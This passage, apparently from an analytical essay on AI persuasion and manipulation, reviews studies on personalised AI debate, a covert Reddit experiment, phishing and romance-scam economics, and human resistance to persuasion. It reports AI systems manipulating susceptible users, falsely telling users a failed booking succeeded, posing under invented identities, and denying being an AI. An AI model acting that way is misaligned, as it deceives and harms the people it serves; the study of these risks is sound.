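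The 81.2% figure compares an AI with people, so it mixes the benefit of personal details with the benefit of being GPT-4. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 separates the two better. Dividing one estimate by the other suggests that the details raised the odds by about 49%. But only 150 people debated each version, and the p-value was 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the effect could easily shrink in a larger trial.

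The format may explain some of the disagreement. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference in style between the personalised and non-personalised versions, and suspect that the personalised one raised different issues. A 200-word message has room for several arguments, one of which may suit the reader even without personalisation.

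The debates also assigned participants a side to defend, regardless of their own views. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to end up closer to their assigned side. The experiment may therefore partly measure how well an opponent stops people from persuading themselves of the side they are defending.

Conversation alone can't explain the disagreement, because personal information added only 0.4 points in the much larger conversational experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Argyle et al. also found little benefit from tailoring. Personal details probably help a little in some settings, but these trials aren't evidence that GPT-4 had found each person's weak spot.

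### The 2026 debater study

The largest 2026 trial shows how persuasive an AI can be without personalisation, though it did not test personalisation itself. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, the study with the elite debaters, told the AI to lead with information whoever it was talking to. They then divided participants in 14 ways, by demographics, politics and psychology, which gave 49 overlapping groups. The AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 46 of them.

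The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who began fairly unfavourable to the position and 3.7 points among those who began fairly favourable. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. These figures compare the AI with humans, so they don't show which people were easiest to persuade. But they do suggest that one approach can work on many kinds of people, which makes a personal lever less necessary.

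### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion by secretly running GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. In OpenAI's test, contractors had rated the same model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile.

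The accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The people they argued with did not know they were talking to an AI and had not agreed to take part in research. Some may have changed their minds out of respect for these invented experiences. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash, so other scientists cannot check the result in the usual way.

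Linch argues that the dishonesty makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. That is a good reason not to ignore the experiment. But the percentile compares the AI with human users, so it doesn't measure how much any tailoring to individuals contributed. An invented victim or counsellor may impress nearly everyone who reads the thread. Unlike most targets of persuasion, the forum's members had also asked for counterarguments.

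### How a persuader could search

An AI doesn't have to rely on a profile that somebody gives it. It could learn about the target as it goes, in a loop known as adaptive search:

1. It tries the lever that looks most promising, perhaps because it worked on similar people.
2. It observes the response, which could be an action, a refusal or a revealing remark.
3. It updates its estimate of how well each lever works on this person.
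4. It chooses again, either repeating what seems to work or testing something it knows less about.

Ginis and Klein compare today's clickbait and scams to cracking a password by trying endless combinations. They expect new systems to predict for whom, when and why a message works. This is difficult because a yes-or-no response contains very little information.

To find out which of two levers works better, a persuader can use a version of the formula for A/B tests that also allows for large differences:

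n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the levers' true success rates, and n is the number of trials of each. For success rates of 10% and 12%, n is 7.85 × 0.1956 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,800. At one attempt a day on the same person, the comparison would take about 21 years. A bigger difference takes far fewer trials to detect. Telling 5% from 30% takes only about 32 trials of each lever, although few people would put up with 64 attempts to manipulate them.

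A persuader can act on a hunch without waiting for statistical significance, but its hunches improve slowly. In the earlier example, one lever has a 30% chance of working and nine have a 5% chance each. If the persuader doesn't know which is which and the first lever it tries fails, the chance that this was the strong one falls only from 10% to 7.6%, and the chance for each of the others rises to 10.3%. This is little better than working through a list, and the target may leave at any moment. If the persuader wants only a single yes, such as a bank transfer, it can learn only from failures, because the first success ends the search.

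The knowledge therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as other people. A company with a million users can easily make the 7,700 or so attempts needed to compare two levers, much as websites do in A/B tests. But it would learn only what works on average. To learn what works on a narrower type of person, it has to repeat the comparison for each type. Ten yes-or-no traits divide people into 1,024 types, so comparing two levers within every type would take about 7.9 million attempts, which is feasible for a large platform but not for a small gang of fraudsters. If different types of people mostly respond alike, as Coppock's evidence suggests, much of the effort would be wasted. A system can also use results from similar types, which reduces the number of attempts needed.

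The other possibility is that the persuader gets more information than a yes or no. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites a finding that an algorithm with 300 of a person's Facebook likes can judge their personality more accurately than their spouse can. In conversation, a person who refuses an investment may add that a brother lost his savings in a similar scheme, and the persuader learns far more from that than from the refusal. However, the small gains from personal information in the political experiments suggest that it is hard to work out what will change someone's mind from their personality or history.

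The reply-selection method in those experiments used both sources, learning from earlier conversations and judging each draft reply in the context of the current one. It made the open models more persuasive, so searching can help, but the gain was modest.

### Training against a model of human choice

Search works much better when a program can practise on simulated people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) recorded people playing simple games and trained a neural network to predict each player's next choice. A second program, the adversary, practised against this network until it could steer the network's choices. The researchers then set the adversary against real people. They had decided against training it directly on humans because people respond slowly and the training needs too many examples.

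In the first game, players repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and some choices earned them a cent. The adversary had to make exactly 25 rewards available on each side, but it could choose when. To steer players toward a target side, it offered that side's rewards when the player was likely to choose it and used up the other side's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose them. The 157 players chose the target side 70% of the time.

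In the second game, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about the individual player. Players made an average of 11.7 errors with the adversary's order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had found a weakness that many people share, so it did not need to find one specific to each player.

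The third game comes closest to ordinary manipulation. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and decided how much to entrust to the adversary. The game tripled that amount, and the adversary chose how much to give back. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, it began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once the player trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. This is an old confidence trick, which the adversary learned without being taught. Another version, trained to make the earnings equal, left a smaller gap between the two sides' earnings, so the same method can encourage cooperation.

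The adversary's success depended on how well it modeled its target. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the simulated human players to choose its preferred side 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the one trained on human data.

Changing a real belief would be far harder. The players had no reason to prefer one square to the other, they responded dozens of times in a few minutes, and the adversary controlled the rewards. To change a political or religious belief, an adversary would also need a model of how people respond to arguments over months, and it couldn't build one from records of choices in short games.

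### Learning to manipulate only the susceptible few

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how a language model could learn whom to manipulate without anyone intending it. They trained models to earn approval from users, as a company might with a chatbot's thumbs-up button. Other language models simulated all the users.

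In one set of conversations, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful wishes, such as taking drugs. Most users approved of sensible advice, but a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful wish. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The model did this by combining the two sources of knowledge that a persuader needs, which were a very large number of past conversations and the clues in each one about the user's character. At first the clues suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the researchers left those traits out. The model treated the two groups differently because that was the best way to get high ratings from both.

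Targeting also made the behaviour hard to detect. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Filtering out harmful examples during training sometimes helped, but it could also produce subtler manipulation. When a booking tool failed, a model trained without filtering learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded. With filtering, it instead learned to talk users out of booking.

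This shows, worryingly, how a system can find vulnerable people, but it doesn't support the premise that almost everyone has a lever. The model found no weakness in the other 98% of users and didn't need one, because good advice already earned their approval. The susceptible users also already wanted to do the harmful thing, so the model didn't need to change their minds.

Another set of conversations was more like persuasion. The users, again simulated, were undecided about something risky, such as trying smoking, and the model learned to leave out the dangers, which made them much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up was unrealistic. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. Talking a real person out of a firm belief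 would probably take longer than that.

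## Phishing and scams: finding one susceptible person among many

A persuader who can't work out what will sway a particular person can instead try the same approach on other people. A scammer can send the same message to thousands of strangers and needs it to work on only a few.

Suppose each of n people falls for a message with probability p, and one person's response doesn't affect another's. The chance that at least one of them falls for it is

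1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula is the same as for trying many levers on one person, with people in place of levers. If p is 1%, a message to 69 people has an even chance of fooling somebody, and a message to 1,000 people has a 99.996% chance. For the chance with 1,000 people to be only 50%, p would have to be about 0.07%.

It is safer to assume independence between attempts on different people than between levers tried on one person. Someone who hangs up on a scam call doesn't warn the next stranger on the list, whereas a target who has seen through one trick may be on guard against another. The main exception is a workplace, where one employee's report can lead the company to block the message for everyone.

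### Harms that need one person and harms that need many

Some harms require only one success. A single stolen password can let an intruder into a company's network, and a single employee may be able to send a large payment. Swaying an election usually takes more than one success. A persuader who wins over 1% of 1,000 voters gains about ten votes. If those voters come from the other side, they can overturn a lead of fewer than 20 votes, but they are far from a majority, and a rival may win them back.

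The result for boards and juries depends on how many members the persuader needs to persuade. The table assumes a 10% chance of success with each person, independent of the others.

| What the persuader needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The only decision-maker | 10% |
| Both of the people who must approve a payment | 1% |
| At least five of nine board members, to win a vote | 0.09% |
| Any one of nine board members, to get a confidential document | 61% |
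| All twelve jurors, to win a unanimous verdict | One in a trillion |
| Any one of twelve jurors, to block a unanimous verdict | 72% |

The same board is therefore much harder to win over than a single decision-maker, but much more likely to leak a document.

Members of real boards and juries talk to one another, so their opinions aren't independent. If all nine board members believed whatever the chair believed, a persuader's chance of winning the vote would rise from 0.09% to 10%, while the chance of getting the document would fall from 61% to 10%. A persuader who knows that a board is split four to four needs to persuade only the ninth member. But a juror who blocks a verdict alone has to hold out against eleven others.

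### The Arup transfer

In 2024, one finance employee at Arup sent scammers $25.6 million. The fraud involved a video call in which, according to Ginis and Klein, every other participant was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person.

Frank Stajano and Paul Wilson studied confidence tricks and listed seven principles that scammers exploit: distraction, deference to authority, following the crowd, the victim's own dishonesty, kindness, need and greed, and time pressure. The Arup call used deference to authority and following the crowd. A senior executive seemed to want the payments, and the presence of other colleagues made the request look normal. In a real meeting, each colleague who goes along with a request is some evidence that it is genuine, but the same scammers had faked all the colleagues on this call.

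The scammers supplied false evidence, which is different from finding a flaw in how someone weighs evidence, so bias alone doesn't explain the loss. Employees usually have good reason to trust colleagues they can see and hear, and a sensible person who didn't know that software could fake a whole meeting might have done the same as the employee. The case also doesn't show how often such calls succeed, because failed attempts seldom make the news.

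### Why scammers tell implausible stories

Sending an email costs almost nothing, but many scams need a long correspondence before the victim pays. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) analysed how the effort of corresponding limits whom a scammer can pursue.

Let d be the share of people who would eventually pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. Pursuing everybody brings in an average of dG − (1 − d)C per person, so it is profitable only if

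d > C / (G + C)

If one person in a hundred would pay, a scam is profitable only when the gain from each victim is more than 99 times the cost of each failed attempt.

When potential victims are rarer than that, the scammer has to choose whom to pursue. In one of Herley's examples, each success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the scammer can tell a likely victim from an unlikely one 90% of the time. If one person in ten would pay, the scammer profits most by pursuing 82% of the potential victims. If one in a hundred would pay, that share falls to 34%, because finding the rest would take too much time spent on people who won't pay. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore reduces the number of actual victims about 24-fold.

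Many scam emails tell absurd stories, perhaps because these put off people who would otherwise reply but grow suspicious before paying. On a website that collects scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34% named some other West African country. A more believable email would get more replies, but the scammer would spend time on many people who never paid.

Herley inferred this purpose from the economics, and scammers may simply be copying one another's emails. The flyingpenguin blog post *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* objects to calling the victims gullible. It argues that some ignore warnings from friends and banks because they trust their own ability to handle the situation. The mathematics applies either way, since it requires only that some people are more likely to pay than others.

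Herley's model also weakens the single-flaw argument. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of scam, and each person is vulnerable to exactly one of them. Everybody then has a weakness, but each scam works on only one person in 10,000. With the costs and screening ability that Herley assumes, the most profitable strategy would defraud fewer than 1% of people, because matching each person to the right scam costs too much.

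### Cheap personal messages

AI threatens this protection by making failures cheaper. If a victim is worth $2,000 and each failed conversation costs $20 in labour, pursuing everyone is profitable only if more than about one person in a hundred is susceptible. If software cuts the cost to 20 cents, that threshold falls to about one in 10,000. The scammer could then afford to tell a believable story and talk to everyone who replied.

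*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, which appeared well before today's language models, classed spear phishing (phishing tailored to a particular target) as hard to do at scale because each target takes research. It also pointed out that even with two million criminals, there would be 1,000 internet users for each one, so most people would never face a persistent attacker. Both limits matter less when software researches the targets and writes the messages.

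Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested automated spear phishing on 101 people recruited through universities. An AI tool searched the web for information about each target, and a language model used it to write them an email. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups and counted how many in each clicked the link.

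| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets. Researching and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI did both for roughly four cents.

With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so they may have been less wary than usual. The human experts sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join a research project, which worked as well as the AI's personalized messages. Detailed profiles had no visible advantage over one well-chosen offer, much as personal details added little in most of the political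 experiments. Heiding and colleagues expect a single offer to work less well on a larger and more varied group.

Most clicks also don't lead to a payment. Lacking better data, the team used a figure from legitimate marketing and assumed that 2.35% of clicks bring in money. About 1.3% of the AI's emails would then do so. At $136 per success, an attacker in a low-wage country would have to target about 10,200 people to recover the cost of building the tool. If only 0.6% of clicks brought in money, the attacker would need about 54,000 targets. These estimates leave out the work of turning a click into cash. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* describes that work as a major obstacle, partly because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers.

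### Phishing at work

Company studies give a better idea of how common susceptibility is, because the emails arrive during ordinary work. In the healthcare study by Ho and colleagues, how many people an attacker would need to target depended heavily on the lure. At the measured rates, an attacker would have to send the email about vacation policy to only nine people to have a 95% chance of fooling at least one, compared with 164 for the least effective password email.

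*Phishing in Organizations* also found that over the 15 months, 25.4% of employees clicked and then took at least one dangerous step, such as entering a password or allowing an attached file to run code.

The 9.8% of employees who clicked on two or more of the eight emails accounted for about half of all clicks, and one person took the dangerous step six times. Many of these repeat clickers may have been unlucky rather than unusually easy to fool. If everyone who saw the same kind of warning had been equally susceptible, about 8% of employees would still have clicked at least twice by chance. Another 3,281 employees clicked once, and the company would have missed them by concentrating on repeat clickers.

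Ho and colleagues found more repeat clicking among the healthcare staff, who received an email every month for eight months. About 26% clicked at least twice, 3.5% clicked at least four times, and one person clicked every time.

Training did little to change this. Staff who had recently completed their annual security course were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before. People who clicked on a simulated email saw a training page, but more than half of these sessions ended within ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, though careful people may also be more likely to finish lessons. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller study by Lain and colleagues, found that training helped slightly. But according to Ho and colleagues, the training worked no better than emails that warned of consequences for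 failing again, so the reminder probably mattered more than the lesson.

The effect of training looks even smaller when an attacker needs only one person to click. Suppose training cuts the share of people who click from 10% to 8.3%, about the improvement Ho and colleagues measured. In a group of 100, the chance that at least one person clicks falls from 99.997% to 99.98%. The number of people who click would still fall by about a sixth, which is worthwhile if each compromised account does separate damage.

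### Age, education and circumstances

*Phishing in Organizations* found that employees aged 18 or 19 were the most likely to click, although many people picture the typical victim as old and poorly educated. Employees in their fifties did worse than both those in their twenties and those over 60. Gender made no difference once the researchers accounted for people's jobs. Employees who mostly used one specialised program clicked more than those who rarely used a computer, so a lack of practice with computers can't fully explain who clicks.

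People over 60 who still have jobs may differ from retired people. The American association AARP cites FBI figures showing that people aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their thirties and forties. Many older people have more savings to lose, so the difference doesn't show that they are easier to fool.

The evidence on education is thinner. Neither company study compared people by education. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, more than half of the university-linked participants who received the better emails clicked. Education therefore does not guarantee safety, but the study had no less educated group for comparison. Education did offer some protection against the mild dark patterns that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested.

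Fixed traits may predict susceptibility less well than people expect, because much depends on what someone is doing when the message arrives. One participant clicked on an offer of research work because they were looking for a job and had the right background, but they might have deleted it had it arrived a month later.

### Scams that build trust over weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in these operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, predominantly survivors of human trafficking.

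Their accounts support Herley's view that scammers don't have the resources to pursue everyone. Workers first contact large numbers of people and ask about their jobs, families and investing experience. They drop people who have little money, reply slowly or keep expressing doubts. They give the rest months of attention, let them withdraw small early profits, and then press them to invest much more.

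Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI instructed to deny it. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human partners 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

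The study was very small, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The human partners had only six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. They also recommended a different app than the AI did, which could explain some of the gap. Above all, installing a free app is much easier than handing over one's savings. But the result suggests that an AI can keep up a false friendship for a week, which studies of single phishing emails can't test.

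All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. None described a scam that ran without people. Forced labour was still cheaper than AI, and senior scammers took over to ask for large sums. About 87% of the staff in one operation worked on the earlier stages, which consist mostly of scripted text conversations, so AI could eventually replace many of these workers.

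These scams fit the single-flaw argument better than phishing does, because the scammer has time to try many tactics on someone who wants the contact to continue. But scammers screen their targets, so their success is weak evidence of how an average person would respond.

### How much fraud involves AI

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints, with total losses of $20.877 billion. For the first time, it counted complaints that mentioned AI separately. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, about 2% of all complaints. They accounted for $893 million, or about 4% of the losses, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*.

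Most of the AI-linked losces came from investment scams. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* puts these losses at $632 million, about 7% of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams overall. The average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams may be unusually costly with or without AI, so this difference doesn't show that AI makes a scam twice as effective.

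The FBI acknowledges that its figures may understate AI's role. Victims can report a deepfake only if they recognise it, and they are even less likely to notice that a scammer used ChatGPT to translate a message.

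## Motivated reasoning and reluctance to update as protection

Some of the habits that psychologists call biases make people slow to change their minds, which could protect them from many persuasion tactics at once. For example, someone who is slow to believe a stranger's story may avoid losing their savings to a scam. The single-flaw argument leaves out this protection because it treats every bias as a weakness that a persuader can exploit. However, the same habits also make people slower to correct their mistakes.

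### Conservatism, motivated reasoning and distrust

Belief conservatism means changing one's mind less than the evidence, taken at face value, would warrant. Researchers often measure it with bags of poker chips. Suppose 70% of the chips in one bag are red and 30% in the other. If someone picks a bag at random and draws a red chip, the chance that it is the mostly red bag is 70%. Most people give a lower figure. The psychologist Ward Edwards summed up such experiments in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968). He reported that people's opinions moved in an orderly way and roughly in proportion to the correct answer, but that it took two to five observations to move them as far as one should have.

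Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more leniently when it supports what one already believes or wants. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave 48 students two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that found deterrence as better conducted by 3.1 points, while opponents rated the other study as better conducted by 1.8 points. Both groups said the mixed evidence had strengthened their original views.

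The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that some motivated reasoning protects a person's place in a group. One voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but the voter can lose friends over it. Rejecting the scientific consensus can therefore be a rational way to show loyalty, even if it is a poor way to find the truth. This may help explain why people whose values are at stake resist even strong arguments.

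Rational distrust of a source can look like motivated reasoning or reluctance to update. A buyer who ignores a dealer's praise for a used car isn't necessarily biased, because the dealer would praise the car whether or not it was any good. If she believes the same praise from an independent mechanic, she distrusts the dealer. If she believes good news only about the models she already likes, whoever is speaking, her reasoning is motivated. If she updates her beliefs too little whatever anyone tells her, she is conservative.

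### How much a skilled persuader's argument should count

Suppose someone thinks a claim is 10% likely to be true, and a persuader then gives a good argument for it. If the claim is true, the persuader had a 90% chance of finding an argument that good. If it is false, the chance was still 60%, because the persuader is clever and the subject is complicated. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the listener's belief should rise to

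(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 = 14%

Even if the listener can't answer the argument, they may be right to change their belief by only four points. The table shows how the result changes with the persuader's ability to argue for falsehoods.

| Chance of finding such a good argument if the claim is false | Belief after hearing it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
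| 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% |

The better a persuader is at arguing for falsehoods, the less weight listeners should give its arguments. If listeners know that a persuader can argue equally well for any claim, its arguments should not change their minds.

They should also learn from its failures. If the persuader with the 60% chance fails to produce a good argument, their belief should fall from 10% to about 3%. Weighted by how often each happens, the rise to 14% and the fall to 3% cancel out, so a perfect Bayesian cannot expect the conversation to leave them more convinced on average.

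### The case for being hard to persuade

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion from experience in his essay *Epistemic learned helplessness*. He found Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric history of the ancient world convincing, then found the rebuttals just as convincing. Other cranks seemed to have overwhelming evidence too, but their theories contradicted one another. Alexander decided that where false arguments sounded as good to him as true ones, he should stop following arguments and trust the experts' consensus. Many people refuse to act on arguments they can't answer, and he considers this a sensible safeguard.

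*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) suggests why people might have evolved such safeguards. Humans learn much from one another, but a speaker can often gain by deceiving a listener. If listeners had no defence, listening would stop being worthwhile. Sperber and colleagues propose that people have mental mechanisms for checking whether a source is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits what they already believe. They compare this to walking through a crowd, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but still keep watch, and take more care when somebody walks erratically.

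This kind of vigilance is more selective than stubbornness. Most people would dismiss a drunk's claim that there is a white elephant around the corner, but they would believe a man who looks about 22 and says he is 29, because he knows his own age and they were only guessing.

Experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert seemed to show that people believe first and doubt later. His participants read statements supposedly about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw whether each was true or false. If something distracted them at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care whether the statements were true. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. This defends human vigilance,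 but it also shows that vigilance is weakest when people have little reason to care, as when they see a cookie banner.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, developed the idea in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. According to the New York Journal of Books review, he argues that these mechanisms let people accept most beneficial messages and reject most harmful ones, so mass persuasion based on falsehoods ultimately fails. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people are less gullible than they are reputed to be, but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. People lose billions of dollars to internet fraud, which supports that doubt, though a scam can be profitable even if almost everyone sees through it.

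### Can motivated reasoning be rational?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst goes further and defends a large part of motivated reasoning. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), he compares looking for a flaw in a study to a puzzle in which you have a few letters and must decide whether they can be completed to make a word. If you find a word, you know the answer, but if you don't, you may have missed it, so you should stay unsure. Similarly, finding a flaw in a study is much more informative than failing to find one.

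People are usually better at spotting flaws in arguments against their own side. Someone with limited time may therefore learn most by scrutinising the studies they disagree with, which is what people do. In one of Dorst's examples, a person who is 25% confident in a claim looks for flaws in a study that supports it and ends up, on average, 24.2% confident. Each such search should make their beliefs more accurate, yet a long series of them can leave two sensible people with extreme and opposite views.

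Dorst's account conflicts with the rule that a rational person can't predict which way their own beliefs will move. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends that rule. Dorst replies that the rule holds only when people can be sure how to interpret their evidence, and that they often can't.

In his model, scrutiny does not protect a listener who has no chance of finding the flaws in a bad argument. The argument persuades them as well as if they had never looked. If the listener has a moderate chance of finding the flaws, scrutiny weakens the argument's effect or even reverses it. An AI that hid its mistakes well enough could therefore mislead a careful reader. It would have more trouble persuading someone who discounted its arguments because they knew it could argue for anything.

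### The same habits protect false beliefs

A person who is 90% sure of a false conspiracy theory might meet honest evidence that should cut their confidence to 50%. If they are so conservative that they need three such pieces of evidence to move as far as one should move them, they will still be 81% sure after seeing the first. This conservatism would have been useful when they first heard the theory, but now it protects the theory.

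Motivated reasoning also leaves people less protected against messages that flatter their group, because they check those messages less carefully. *Party over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) found that people's attitudes to a welfare policy depended almost entirely on which party they thought supported it, and very little on what the policy would do. They also denied that their party had influenced them.

Conservatism may not even protect people against weak evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, varied the strength of the evidence in a version of the poker-chip experiment. When a signal should have moved people from 50% to more than about 64%, they moved too little, as Edwards would have predicted. They tended to move too far in response to weaker signals, and treated the weakest as twice as strong as they were.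 Earlier experiments had mostly missed this because they used stronger signals. Prices in sports betting and stock options showed the same pattern, so it isn't confined to games with small stakes.

Overreaction to weak signals could help a persuader who has many weak arguments and no good ones. But people in the experiment also gave too little weight to the number of signals they saw, which would partly offset their overreaction to each one. They also knew exactly how strong each signal was, which people listening to an argument rarely know.

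### How rarely corrections backfire

Some accounts suggest that people defend their beliefs so fiercely that correcting them would be useless or worse. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did (Poynter, 2016). Researchers called this the backfire effect. It resembles reactance, but is triggered by unwelcome information rather than pressure.

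The backfire effect has been hard to replicate. In an early set of experiments, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 36 issues and found backfire only on Iraqi weapons. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) extended the work to 52 issues and more than 10,100 people and found no correction that reliably caused backfire. Corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018). Swire-Thompson (2022) adds that studies have reported backfire caused by people's worldviews only in subgroups of participants, and not consistently in the same ones.

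The death penalty experiment also gives a different result with a better design. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the original design with 118 people and got very similar results, with people again reporting that their views had become more extreme. But that design, from Lord and colleagues, had no control group and asked students to judge how much their own views had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different mixtures of evidence, both supporters and opponents moved toward the evidence they saw. People can apparently call a study poor and still let it influence them.

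Guess and Coppock also tested information about gun control on 2,122 Americans shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when emotions were strong. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018) reports no sign that the information moved either side against the evidence, though averages can't rule out that a few individuals moved that way. An older study, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes people more extreme, but not often.

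Motivated reasoning therefore seems to make people slower to change their minds without preventing it. This openness helps anyone correcting a falsehood, and it helps explain how chatbots have weakened belief in conspiracy theories, but it also helps a persuader who invents evidence. Mercier himself says in *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated* that people nearly always move in the expected direction, though perhaps not far enough, when they get a good argument based on facts or on an authority they trust, so how well they are protected depends on whom they trust.

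### Chatbots and misplaced trust

According to Harkness (2020), Mercier suggests that people's intuitions about whom to trust evolved in a world where they got to know one another face to face over a long time. A chatbot can pass the usual checks without deserving trust. It shows its competence every day by answering questions about recipes and spreadsheets, and it sounds friendly, but its operator can give it a new goal overnight without changing its manner.

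Sperber and colleagues say that people ought to adjust their trust to the topic and the circumstances, but often save effort by relying on a general impression. Their example is a woman whose opinion of Japanese prints is usually reliable, but less so when she is selling one. Someone who has learned to trust a chatbot on cooking may likewise not notice when it starts selling, just as many readers in the experiment with sponsored books did not notice.

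Of the personal characteristics that Costello and colleagues examined in their conspiracy experiments, attitudes to AI best predicted how easily people changed their beliefs. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more readily in either direction, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. Political identity, religiosity and age made no reliable difference. Frequent use may teach people where AI goes wrong, but the experiments can't show this because people chose how much to use it.

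The participants' vigilance also did not help them identify the dishonest persuader. In the first experiment, they rated the model that argued for conspiracy theories as no more biased than the one that argued against them. Their trust in AI even rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale after the model promoted a conspiracy theory. However, they had started out unsure, so they had no firm belief that conservatism could protect. They would probably have resisted more if a chatbot had argued against something they were certain of.

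### When removing a bias makes someone easier to manipulate

Conservatism can offset misplaced trust. For the claim that began at 10%, suppose the listener thinks the persuader would find such a good argument for a false claim only 10% of the time, when the real figure is 60%. A listener who applied Bayes' theorem correctly to this mistaken assumption would become 50% sure. A conservative listener with the same assumption, who needs three arguments to move as far as a single argument should move them, would become only 19% sure, which is closer to the correct 14%. Correcting this person's conservatism but not their trust would increase their error from about 5 percentage points to 36.

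If the source is as honest as the listener thinks, the correct answer is 50% and the conservative listener is badly wrong. Removing conservatism therefore makes people easier to manipulate when they overestimate their sources' honesty, can't check what they hear, and get much of their information from persuaders who would argue for anything. It helps people who mostly hear from reliable sources or can tell which sources are reliable.

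Whether removing motivated reasoning protects someone depends on what the persuader wants them to believe. A party loyalist who became even-handed would be less likely to believe invented scandals about the other party, but more likely to believe invented scandals about their own. Since many persuaders appeal to their targets' loyalties, even-handedness may protect people more often than it exposes them.

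Distrusting a motivated source is not a bias, but people are sometimes told to judge the argument and not the person making it, which amounts to giving up that distrust. The advice works well between people who can find the flaws in each other's reasoning. If people followed it with a persuader whose errors they couldn't find, they would lose the defence that depends least on their being clever.

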